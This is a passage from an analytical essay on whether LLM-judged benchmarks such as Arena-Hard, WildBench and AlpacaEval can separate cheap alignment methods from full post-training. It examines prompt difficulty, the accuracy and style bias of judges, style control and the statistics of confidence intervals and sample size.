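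Each WildBench task has a checklist of five to ten questions, which the judge reads before assessing an answer. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted the checklists, and Lin and colleagues reviewed them. The questions are specific to the task, whereas MT-Bench's instructions give the same general criteria for every question. In one comparison, adding the checklists slightly raised the correlation between WildBench's scores and human rankings, from 0.905 to 0.925.

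WildBench has two scores. For WB-Score, GPT-4-Turbo rates a single answer from 1 to 10, where 5 is borderline acceptable, and each rating S becomes

S′ = (S − 5) × 2.

Lin and colleagues subtract 5 from each rating and double the result, which they say helps to differentiate models. The leaderboard evidently then multiplies the average by ten, so an average rating of 8 appears as 60. This rescaling makes the gaps between models look larger, but it stretches the confidence intervals by the same factor, so it cannot separate any additional pairs.

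For WB-Reward, the judge compares the model's answer with a baseline's. The model gets +1 if its answer is much better, +0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. An optional rule counts a slight win as a tie when the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters. The final score is the average over three baselines of different strength: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat.

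Using three baselines reduces the floor effect. On a scale from −100 to 100, Llama-2-7B-chat and the weaker Gemma-2B score −71.8 and −87.8 against GPT-4-Turbo, 16 points apart. Against Llama-2-70B-chat they score −27.8 and −60.8, 33 points apart. Verdicts probably vary more from prompt to prompt when the baseline is closer in quality to the model being tested, which would offset some of this gain. Even so, the choice of baseline matters for studies of cheap alignment, because many use small models that would lose nearly every comparison with GPT-4-Turbo.

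### What an easy prompt and a hard one can reveal

AlpacaEval includes the question "How do I wrap a present neatly?" Any competent assistant can list the steps, so the judge has little to compare except tone, layout and length. A base model learns these from URIAL's three examples. A tie on this prompt would be unsurprising even if one assistant were far better at reasoning.

One WildBench task asks for an essay on the G20 summit's effect on the global economy, trade, development and the role of young people. The user wants more than 1,200 words, beautiful and poetic language, plenty of facts and data, and references to ancient Indian history. The checklist has a question on each of these requirements, so an assistant that stops at 700 words or leaves out the Indian history can score lower than another whose prose is equally pleasant.

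Style still counts in the G20 task, since one checklist question is whether the language is poetic. Another is whether the essay includes a significant amount of factual data, and an assistant could meet that criterion with invented figures unless the judge noticed. But the task gives a weaker assistant many more ways to fail than the present-wrapping question does.

The average user query is 165 characters long in AlpacaEval, 406 in Arena-Hard and 979 in WildBench. Including the earlier turns of the conversation, which the model also has to read, raises WildBench's average to about 3,400. Longer queries usually contain more conditions that an assistant can miss, but length is an imperfect sign of difficulty. A user can paste in a long text and ask for something trivial, and a one-line request for a proof may be very hard.

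The type of task also matters. In September 2024, Lin and colleagues published a leaderboard with WB-Scores for five groups of tasks. The table shows the scores for two pairs of models from that leaderboard.

| Task group | GPT-4o | Llama-2-70B-chat | Gap | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and advice | 58.6 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 52.3 | 39.3 | 13.0 |
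| Creative tasks | 59.1 | 40.0 | 19.1 | 54.3 | 43.6 | 10.7 |
| Reasoning and planning | 60.2 | 26.8 | 33.4 | 50.1 | 34.4 | 15.7 |
| Coding and debugging | 60.5 | 9.3 | 51.2 | 44.7 | 22.0 | 22.7 |
| Mathematics and data | 57.3 | 4.2 | 53.1 | 42.1 | 17.0 | 25.1 |

The gap between GPT-4o and Llama-2-70B-chat is more than twice as large on coding and mathematics as on information and creative tasks. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, may favour another OpenAI model, but the gap between the two Llama 3 models, both from Meta, shows the same pattern. More than half of AlpacaEval's prompts are requests for information, where both pairs are relatively close.

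By a rough calculation, the mix of prompts alone can nearly double the gap between two models. Suppose 6% of prompts involve coding and 3% mathematics, as in AlpacaEval, and the remaining 91% behave like WildBench's information tasks. GPT-4o's lead over Llama-2-70B-chat would then be about 23 points. If 57% of the prompts involved coding and the rest were spread evenly over the other four groups, the lead would be about 43 points. The actual gap on AlpacaEval would probably be smaller than 23 points, because WildBench has already removed the easiest information requests.

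### Objections to the harder sets

The calculation also supports the argument against harder sets. Lin and colleagues count more than 57% of Arena-Hard's prompts as coding and debugging, a far larger share than in most people's use of an assistant. A cheap alignment method could therefore do badly on Arena-Hard mainly because it is bad at programming. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects. The cut-off makes this likely, since a request for a story or personal advice rarely needs technical accuracy and problem-solving as well as the other qualities.

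WildBench avoids the worst of this by keeping WildChat's mix of categories, so it isn't dominated by information requests, as AlpacaEval is, or by coding, as Arena-Hard is. But Lin and colleagues had already removed the tasks that all three models rated easy, so a WildBench information request is harder than an ordinary one. The benchmark therefore measures how assistants handle people's more demanding requests, and doesn't settle the earlier argument that the easy ones may matter more to most users.

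Lin and colleagues also defend their mix by comparing WildBench with human votes. They used Chatbot Arena's ranking for hard English prompts as the reference and calculated how strongly each benchmark's scores correlated with it, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

| Benchmark | Top 6 models | All 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench, WB-Reward | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| WildBench, WB-Score | 0.96 | 0.94 |
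| Arena-Hard | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The harder sets do better among the six strongest models, but six is a very small sample. Across all 14, AlpacaEval's correlation is higher than Arena-Hard's, though Arena-Hard does better on rank order alone. So easy prompts seem good enough to sort models that differ widely, and are weak mainly when models are close. Claims that a cheap method matches full post-training nearly always involve models with close scores.

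Another objection is that language models chose the prompts. LMSYS admits that this could bias the selection. In Arena-Hard, GPT-4-Turbo both selected the prompts and judged the answers, so the selection may favor prompts whose answers it can easily judge. WildBench relies on GPT-4-Turbo almost as heavily, using it as one of three difficulty raters, one of two checklist writers, a baseline and the judge.

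Li and colleagues checked their use of GPT-4-Turbo as the annotator in two ways. First, they had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro label 200 prompts, and GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the majority label on each quality 85.6% of the time. Second, they repeated the whole selection with Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct in place of GPT-4-Turbo. In a test on ten models, the new set separated 84.4% of pairs, against 88.9% for the original, and both separated more pairs than randomly chosen prompts did. Arena-Hard's ability to separate models therefore doesn't depend on one annotator. But all of these annotators are language models, so the checks could not reveal a preference they share.

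Chatbot Arena's Hard Prompts ranking, which the site introduced in May 2024, goes further towards answering the objection because people judged the answers, although a language model still chose the prompts. Llama-3-70B-Instruct labelled more than a million of the site's prompts for the same seven qualities, and about 20% scored 6 or higher. Li, Chiang and Dunlap then ranked models on those prompts alone, using visitors' votes.

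The small Llama-3-8B-Instruct was about level with GPT-4-0314 across all English prompts but fell well below it on the hard ones. This fits the second view, which predicts that apparent ties disappear when the prompts get harder, and no machine judge was involved. However, these are two very different models, so the result isn't direct evidence about two ways of aligning the same model. GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Microsoft's Phi-3 all improved their standing on the hard prompts, so harder prompts don't simply favour whichever model was already ahead.

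### Newer sets and the leading models of 2026

Arena-Hard's prompts and baseline are fixed, and strong models quickly reached similar scores on it. On Li and colleagues' own leaderboard, which includes models released up to August 2024, the top five have win rates between 77.6% and 79.3%, and all of their confidence intervals overlap. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a record of GPT-4's verdicts on 72 models from 2024 and earlier, shows similar bunching. Its scores are average verdicts from 0 to 1, and OpenAI's o1-mini leads with 0.79. Three models from three developers come after it and o1-preview, with scores of 0.716, 0.715 and 0.714. None of these scores is close to the maximum, so models can bunch together well below it.

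The project has since released Arena-Hard v2.0. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the project's code repository, lists 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts for this version, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. The separate creative-writing set covers some of what the original quality cut-off excluded.

In November 2025, LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) added an expert ranking, which uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares this ranking with the general one on data from 1 December 2025, after adjusting for answer length and formatting (style control). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were rated 1460 and 1465 on general prompts, and 1545 and 1440 on expert prompts. On the usual Elo scale for such ratings, Grok's 5-point lead on general prompts means winning about 51% of votes between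 the two, excluding ties, while Claude's 105-point lead on expert prompts means winning about 65%.

LMArena chose this pair because it illustrates the point well, so the pair probably overstates the usual difference. The voters changed along with the prompts. An expert who asks a hard question in their own field can spot a mistake that a casual visitor would miss, and LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. Some of the extra separation may therefore come from better judges, which would support the third explanation of the parity as much as the second.

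The same analysis has some bearing on post-training, because developers usually teach "thinking" models to reason at length before they answer, and mostly do so after pretraining. Among the 139 models compared, the median thinking model rated 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, and the median non-thinking model 9 points lower. This fits the idea that hard prompts reveal benefits of post-training that easy ones hide. But thinking models also tend to be newer and to have better base models, and Opus 4.5's rating rose more on expert prompts without thinking (85 points) than with it (about 52).

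The site, now called Arena, still had expert and occupational rankings in March 2026, according to *How to see AI Rankings in Arena Leaderboards* (Arena, 2026). Each model now has a "rank spread", the range of positions that its confidence interval allows, so readers can see which models the votes fail to separate. Other benchmark developers are also moving to professional work. *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, has 1,346 tasks in 80 categories, including finance, healthcare, law and education, and grades the answers with rubrics. The group says it built the benchmark because models' scores on conventional benchmarks have levelled off.

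LMArena's comparison shows that expert prompts could separate some leading models at the end of 2025. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the comparison doesn't establish whether this is still true in late 2026. The original Arena-Hard is a poor choice for testing leading models, since it could not separate the top five even in 2024. It is more useful for the small open models on which researchers usually test cheap alignment methods. Llama-2-7B-chat wins 4.6% of its comparisons there, Llama-3-8B-Instruct 20.6% and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 55.7%, which leaves plenty of room for a better or worse alignment method to change the score.

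## The view that the judge, not the prompt, sets the limit

A harder prompt gives the better assistant more room to write a better answer, but this raises its win rate only if the judge picks that answer. On a difficult question, the judge may be unable to tell which answer is right. The third explanation of the parity is that judges respond mostly to style. If so, a lightweight method that produces the right style could match full post-training on any set of prompts.

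An inaccurate judge shrinks the measured difference between methods, which makes hard prompts look like easy ones. Suppose that on 500 hard prompts, full post-training gives the better answer on 40%, a cheap method does so on 10%, and the two are equally good on the rest, where the judge guesses. If the judge always recognises the better answer, full post-training has a win rate of 65%. If the judge is right two times in three, the win rate is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50.6% to 59.4%. If the judge guesses every time, the win rate is 50%.

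### How accurate judges are on hard questions

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on several sets of paired answers. The MT-Bench set has 2,391 pairs, labeled with the answer that human experts preferred. JudgeBench has 350 items, including mathematics and coding problems, labeled with the objectively correct answer.

| Judge | Matches the experts' preference (MT-Bench) | Picks the correct answer (JudgeBench) |
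|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on JudgeBench, so GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, was closer to guessing than to perfect accuracy. MT-Bench's human labels separate judges as poorly as its questions separate assistants. All 21 judges scored between 78.8% and 85.1% on MT-Bench, so a developer who checked judges only against those labels would have thought GPT-4o nearly as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

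AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench all used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It was not among the 21, but it is older than GPT-4o and was probably no more accurate. The third explanation is therefore plausible for findings from 2023 and 2024, but much weaker for an evaluation that uses one of the best judges of 2026. However, some of the newer models may have seen JudgeBench's questions in training, which would inflate their scores. Norman and colleagues also did not test whether each judge could solve the problems itself, so their results don't show how well judges do on questions they cannot answer.

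Norman and colleagues argue that even the MT-Bench figures exaggerate how good judges are, because two judges can agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

They report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement explains only part of this drop, because with two equally common verdicts it is 50%, and 85% would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the 85% leaves out. Claims of parity depend on judges recognising when two answers are equally good, and judges seem to be particularly bad at this.

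### The same prompts with four different judges

Li and colleagues ran Arena-Hard with four judges in turn, keeping the prompts and the 20 assistants the same. They used Chatbot Arena's English ranking as the reference.

| Judge | Separability | Agreement with confidence | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 87.4% | 90.9% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.7% | 66.7% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.1% | 84.8% | 95.2% |
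| Llama-3-70B | 81.6% | 65.6% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together | 89.5% | 91.5% | 96.5% |

Across the four single judges, separability varied by only 6 points, but agreement with the human ranking varied by 25. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of model pairs. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, Arena-Hard still separated more than three times that share, but it often ranked the wrong model in a pair higher.

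To reach 65.6% agreement, Llama-3-70B must have confidently reversed roughly 10 to 25 pairs, while GPT-4-Turbo can have reversed at most about eight. These estimates count only the pairs that the reference separates, about 163 of the 190 possible. GPT-4-Turbo's agreement is higher than its separability, which the paper's own definition does not allow, so Li and colleagues evidently used the blog post's rule, which counts only those pairs.

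The confidence intervals did not show this, because resampling cannot reveal a preference that affects all of a judge's verdicts. Hard prompts can separate the models' scores under almost any judge, but whether the better model ranks first depends on the judge. The human ranking has its own faults, but it does not reflect a single model's preferences.

### What judges reward

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the preferences behind Arena-Hard's verdicts. They rewrote the judge's instructions so that it had to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Most of the assistants were versions of Llama-3-8B with different post-training, so the study comes closer to comparing alignment methods than most judge studies do.

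They then correlated the assistants' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. Averaged over four judges, the correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. The instructions had defined good style as varied and conversational, without long lists or stock introductions, but a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model that wrote wordy, blandly polite answers scored higher than GPT-4.

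These correlations are only suggestive, because a model that writes well is often more accurate too. Feuer and colleagues therefore altered the answers of the best-scoring assistant in four ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. A sarcastic tone cut the score by 96% and compressing the text cut it by 63%. Introducing a factual error cut it by only 13%, not much more than making the vocabulary repetitive (8%).

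But the four changes differed in size. The sarcastic version rewrote every sentence, while the wrong version changed one important fact. In a long answer about building a chatbot, for example, the researchers changed only one recommendation, to advise against putting the data into a consistent format. The compressed version also left out helpful tips that a user might have wanted. The experiment shows that GPT-4o-mini often overlooks or forgives one serious error in a polished answer, but not that a judge would accept an answer that was wrong throughout.

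Feuer and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying tendencies that could explain why several ratings rise and fall together. It used 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments on Arena-Hard and found three factors, which together explain about 64% of the variation:

- **Quality** (41%) combines correctness, completeness and style in nearly equal parts.
- **Accuracy** (12%) depends mostly on correctness.
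- **Brevity** (11%) depends mostly on conciseness.

Safety hardly contributed to any of them. GPT-4o's ratings of correctness and style apparently both reflected one general impression of the answer. The smaller accuracy factor suggests that its judgments were not purely about style, since it could sometimes rate an answer as correct but badly presented, or wrong but well presented.

Another of their tests challenges the second explanation most directly. They replaced Arena-Hard's carefully filtered prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Changing the baseline model or the judge's instructions had a larger effect. If the ranking depended mostly on the prompts, replacing them should have changed it more. But questions for historians can be hard, and a ranking can keep its order while the gaps between models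 shrink, so the test doesn't show whether the new prompts separated the models as confidently as the originals.

Not every surface feature raises the score a judge gives. When Feuer and colleagues added scholarly references to make the answers look authoritative, the score fell by almost half, and GPT-4o-mini's output often described the references as unnecessary.

### SOS-Bench: judged scores against measured abilities

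To compare judges' preferences with something measurable, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests into SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark). Its 152,380 questions all have known answers and fall into three groups: world knowledge (which includes mathematics, coding and reasoning), instruction following and safety. The researchers treat these as rough measures of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, respectively. The link between world knowledge and honesty is the loosest, since a model that does well on knowledge tests can still be dishonest. According to their list of tests, more than four-fifths of the questions concern safety and only about 740 concern instruction following, so instruction-following scores have wide margins of error.

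The table shows Llama-3-8B after SFT on two datasets, Tulu and Magpie, and after DPO on top of each.

| Training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, SFT | 25.5 ± 0.5 | 43.8 ± 3.6 | 50.6 ± 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Tulu, SFT and DPO | 24.5 ± 0.5 | 44.5 ± 3.6 | 51.0 ± 0.3 | 12.4 |
| Magpie, SFT | 23.6 ± 0.5 | 36.6 ± 3.4 | 43.9 ± 0.3 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, SFT and DPO | 21.8 ± 0.5 | 38.5 ± 3.4 | 48.9 ± 0.3 | 40.8 |

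The Tulu and Magpie models share a base model. After SFT alone, the Tulu model beats the Magpie model on all three SOS-Bench measures, and none of the intervals overlap. Arena-Hard's prompts are hard, yet it gives the Magpie model a win rate four times as high as the Tulu model's. Users might still prefer the Magpie model's answers, and Arena-Hard is designed to predict preferences. But a reader who took its score as evidence of greater ability would choose the wrong model.

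DPO more than doubled both models' win rates. World knowledge scores fell slightly, and the changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Only the Magpie model's 5-point gain in safety suggests a substantial improvement. A judge can therefore report a large difference between models whose measured abilities hardly differ, as well as miss a real difference.

In the LIMA study, Zhou and colleagues found that extra training examples stopped helping, but they relied on ChatGPT's grades. In the SOS-Bench study, Feuer and colleagues found that models trained on larger SFT datasets tended to do better on world knowledge, instruction following and safety, and that Arena-Hard was the only measure that did not follow this trend. This pattern would be expected if LIMA's plateau came from using ChatGPT as the grader. However, the SOS-Bench study's datasets also differed in content,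 and Feuer and colleagues credit both the variety of prompts and the amount of data.

Their broader claim, that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete abilities, goes further than their data. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. Chatbot Arena's human votes had correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 with the same collections, so part of the gap reflects a general difference between preference and correctness. The researchers also warn against assuming that every judged benchmark has Arena-Hard's biases.

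### Rerunning and rewording the judgment

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) changed only the judging. The experiment used the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, about half coding and half mathematics, with fixed answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. GPT-4.1 judged the answers by either Arena-Hard's usual criteria or a rule that accuracy comes first. It either reasoned before its verdict or gave the verdict alone, and it was either given no description of the task or told that the task was coding assistance. Yorke ran all eight combinations of these choices at least twice at temperature zero, which should make a model's output vary least. An earlier experiment replaced GPT-4.1 with two other judges.

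| Change from the usual setup | Change in GPT-4.1 mini's score (out of 100) | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None (a rerun) | about 1 point | 21.2% |
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% |
| Verdict without reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | +0.18 | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | −3.97 | 35.0% |

When Yorke reran the same setup without changes, a fifth of the outcomes (wins, ties or losses) changed, but the score hardly moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Yorke concludes that a stable score doesn't show that individual verdicts are repeatable. A setup may be good enough to compare two models overall but too unreliable to label single answers. Yorke therefore recommends that evaluators who rely on individual verdicts rerun every setup and report how many verdicts change.

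Claims of parity rest on overall scores, so the 4-point shifts matter more for them than the random changes do. GPT-4.1 mini averaged between 53.0 and 53.9 in the four setups where the judge, GPT-4.1, reasoned first, and between 49.4 and 49.9 in the four where the judge gave only a verdict. The same answers therefore looked slightly unequal or level depending on the judge's instructions. Most of the difference came from ties, which under the usual criteria rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts when the judge stopped reasoning first. Yorke lacked correct labels for nearly all the prompts, so the experiment can't show which result is more accurate.

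Yorke checked the answers to one programming prompt by running them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three examples in the question and o3-mini's passed all three, but the usual setup recorded a decisive win for the failing program. The working program won under the accuracy-first instructions, with both replacement judges, and when Yorke repeated the usual setup. This single case can't show how often such errors occur.

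GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in three runs with the same setup, because several models near it had almost the same score. Yorke had chosen two closely matched models, so verdicts on less evenly matched models would probably change less. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts changed at temperature 1, where a model's output varies more, and that combining several trials made the result much steadier. The least stable 28% of questions needed 15 or more trials to reach 90% reliability.

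A judge may also fail to follow its instructions. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tried to predict each overall verdict on Arena-Hard from the same judge's ratings on five criteria. If the judge used the criteria as instructed, the prediction should have worked well. The ratings left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and as much as 90% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model that did not reason first. Scores for most pairs of criteria were also correlated above 0.93, so a correctness score, for example, added little information to a style score.

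Feuer and colleagues argue that Arena-Hard's final ranking hides this disorder, because after the Bradley–Terry calculation the criteria predict the scores almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). But averaging over hundreds of prompts would also remove harmless random noise, so a tidy ranking alone is not evidence of a problem. The judges they tested were fairly weak and did not include Arena-Hard's usual judge.

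Judges that rate one answer at a time have a further weakness, because they must apply the scoring scale consistently. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models judge whether answers to questions were accurate. The design of the test rarely affected how often the judges were right, but switching models changed their leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, warn that a score can change when only the evaluator is different. Ratings from two papers that used different judges are therefore weak evidence that two alignment methods are equal.

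*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) attributes much of the limit to the rating format. It estimates a noise floor for several benchmarks, below which a difference in scores could easily be noise. The floors range from 0.41 to 1.24 on a scale of 0 to 5. The paper collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from other work, and all of them were smaller than MT-Bench's floor. URIAL's overall scores differed from those of the tuned models by at most 0.19 on a similar scale. URIAL's test set was much larger than MT-Bench, so its floor may be lower, but a gap that small is weak evidence in either direction. The paper also found that language models were more self-consistent than human experts under the same conditions, so replacing the judge with people would not automatically remove the noise.

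### Controlling for style

Defenders of judged benchmarks reply that evaluators can measure a judge's stylistic preferences and correct for them. Li and colleagues added four features of each answer to the Bradley–Terry model behind Arena-Hard's scores: length and the density of headings, bold text and lists. The model estimates how much each feature affects the judge's choices, then compares the assistants as if their answers had the same length and formatting. To test this, the researchers told Llama-3.1-70B to change its style and measured the effect on its score.

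| Instruction to Llama-3.1-70B | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use more formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Use no formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for more detail raised the uncontrolled score by 9 points. With style control, the same request lowered the score by about 2 points, so a developer could no longer gain from padding. But the correction may go too far. Extra formatting made almost no difference to the uncontrolled score but lowered the style-controlled score by nearly 7 points. Either the answers were worse and the formatting had hidden this from the judge, or the correction removed a benefit that this model had never received.

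Li and colleagues also compared Arena-Hard with Chatbot Arena's ranking for hard English prompts, after applying style control to the human votes. Agreement with confidence rose from 94.4% to 98.6% when the Arena-Hard scores were style-controlled too, and separability was almost unchanged at 86.8%. This is good evidence that Arena-Hard measures more than length and layout.

Style control adjusts for features that a program can count, so it cannot correct for a confident tone or help a judge detect a wrong answer, such as a plausible but invalid proof. Tuned models and URIAL's examples share many habits that it doesn't adjust for, including the friendly opening and the orderly explanation. The judge's high agreement with human voters doesn't show that it detects wrong answers, because voters can miss them too.

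Newer judges may need less correction for length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict, at most 0.0103 for any of their 21 judges. The correlation was also close to zero for GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B, both from 2024, so the improvement over earlier findings may come more from the instructions or the measure than from better models. Some judges still favoured one position. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time, yet one position won about 69% of its comparisons, so repeating its judgments would not have revealed the bias. Showing each pair in both orders, as Arena-Hard does, balances out this bias but not a preference for a certain kind of answer.

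### Checklists, pooled judges and stronger judges

WildBench's checklists are meant to focus the judge on what the user asked for. Lin and colleagues found that correlation with human rankings rose slightly with checklists, but the models they ranked differed widely in quality, so the result is little evidence of how well checklists separate two aligned versions of the same base model. A checklist can remind the judge to check whether an essay contains data or a program handles an empty file, but the judge must still work out whether the data are true and the program runs.

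Pooling judges helps when their errors differ. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo favoured OpenAI's models over Anthropic's slightly more than human voters did, and that adding Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced this bias. The pair also had higher separability and agreement than either judge alone, though agreement was only 91.5%, compared with 90.9% for GPT-4-Turbo. Lin and colleagues tried GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral-Large as judges on WildBench and found that the choice hardly affected the ranking, so they recommend using one. This differs from the result of Arena-Hard's judge swap, perhaps because WildBench's checklists gave all three judges the same points to look for.

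A pool of judges cannot correct a preference that all its members share. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, the overall scores of all four judges followed style almost exactly, so averaging them would have preserved the pattern. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that judges from different model families disagree about twice as much as judges from the same family, which makes a mixed pool more independent. However, mixing families did not reduce the number of judges required. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) tried to correct the judge's verdicts statistically, because they leaned too far towards stronger models, but a gap between judged and human ratings remained after the correction.

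Using a stronger judge is the only one of these repairs that directly addresses errors of fact and reasoning. Researchers usually test cheap alignment methods on small open models, and the best judges of 2026 are far more capable than those models, so they should catch many errors that GPT-4 Turbo missed. If a question has a checkable answer, a program or an answer key can replace the judge. Neither remedy works as well for open-ended requests to the strongest assistants, because those requests have no answer key and the assistants may make mistakes that no available judge can find.

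## Is it difficulty or the number of prompts that separates models?

Even a perfect judge could fail to separate two assistants if it compared them on too few prompts. Arena-Hard has harder prompts than MT-Bench, but also several times as many, so its much higher separability doesn't show how much difficulty contributes.

A benchmark separates two models when the gap between their scores is large compared with the chance variation in those scores. Chance variation is higher when there are few prompts, or when the judge picks a winner almost at random if both answers are fine. The gap is narrower when the baseline is much weaker or stronger than the models, or when nearly every good answer gets a 9 on the rating scale. Adding prompts reduces the chance variation but does not widen the gap.

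### How much a score varies by chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. Another draw would give a slightly different score, and the standard error (SE) measures how far the score would typically move. For an average of n independent ratings with standard deviation s, it is

SE(mean rating) = s / √n.

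For a win rate p on n prompts, where every verdict is a win or a loss, it is

SE(win rate) = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving the interval takes four times as many prompts.

Suppose a model's MT-Bench ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. If its 160 ratings were independent, the standard error would be 0.16 points, and the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.31 points on each side of the mean. The intervals of two such models would overlap unless their mean scores differed by more than about 0.6 points. GPT-4 was within about a point of the maximum score in 2023.

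The 160 ratings are not independent, however, because they come in pairs from 80 conversations. In the mathematics question described earlier, a model that miscalculates f(2) in the first turn will probably also miss the solution to f(x) = 0 in the second, so the second rating partly repeats the first. If the two ratings have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + r). In the example, it rises from 0.16 to 0.19 when r is 0.5, and to 0.22 when r is 1, the same as if MT-Bench had only 80 independent ratings.

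Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between scores within a group. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to bootstrapping by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.

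Li and colleagues count MT-Bench as 160 prompts. If they resampled its turns separately, their intervals are too narrow, and MT-Bench separates even fewer pairs of models than they report. Arena-Hard has a similar problem because the judge compares the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. Its published intervals extend about 2.5 points on each side of a win rate near 50%, whereas 500 independent wins and losses would give 4.4 points. Ties explain some of the difference because they make scores vary less, but treating the two verdicts on each prompt as independent probably explains some too.

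Asking for several answers to each question also reduces noise, but Miller finds that it can remove at most two-thirds of the variance in an example where question difficulty is evenly spread. The rest comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it.

Separability is a stricter test than testing the difference between two scores directly. If two models have equal standard errors, their confidence intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by 3.9 standard errors, while a direct test needs a difference of 2.8. Miller recommends a paired analysis, which averages the difference between the two models' scores on each question. Questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so part of the variation cancels out. If the models' scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5, the paired test needs a difference of only about 2 standard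 errors.

Researchers who compare two alignment methods on the same prompts can therefore detect a gap about half as large as separability requires. The test needs each method's score on every prompt, so published averages are not enough. Many evaluations lack even an error bar, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such calculations.

### How easy prompts increase the number needed

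The following illustration generalises the earlier invented example, in which only 80 of 805 prompts could tell two models apart. Here that share is h, and a judge compares the two models directly and must always pick a winner. The better model again wins 70% of the time on the useful prompts and half the time on the rest. The better model's overall win rate is

0.7h + 0.5(1 − h) = 0.5 + 0.2h.

To find how many prompts would reveal this advantage, researchers choose a significance level and a power. A 5% level means that two equal models would appear different one time in twenty. A power of 80% means that the test detects a real difference four times in five. Miller's sample-size formula then becomes

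n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap².

Near a win rate of 50%, the variance of a single verdict is about 0.25. The gap is 0.2h, so

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.25 / (0.2h)² ≈ 49 / h².

| Share of prompts that can tell the models apart (h) | Better model's win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | about 4,900 |
| 0.2 | 54% | about 1,230 |
| 0.4 | 58% | about 307 |
| 0.8 | 66% | about 77 |

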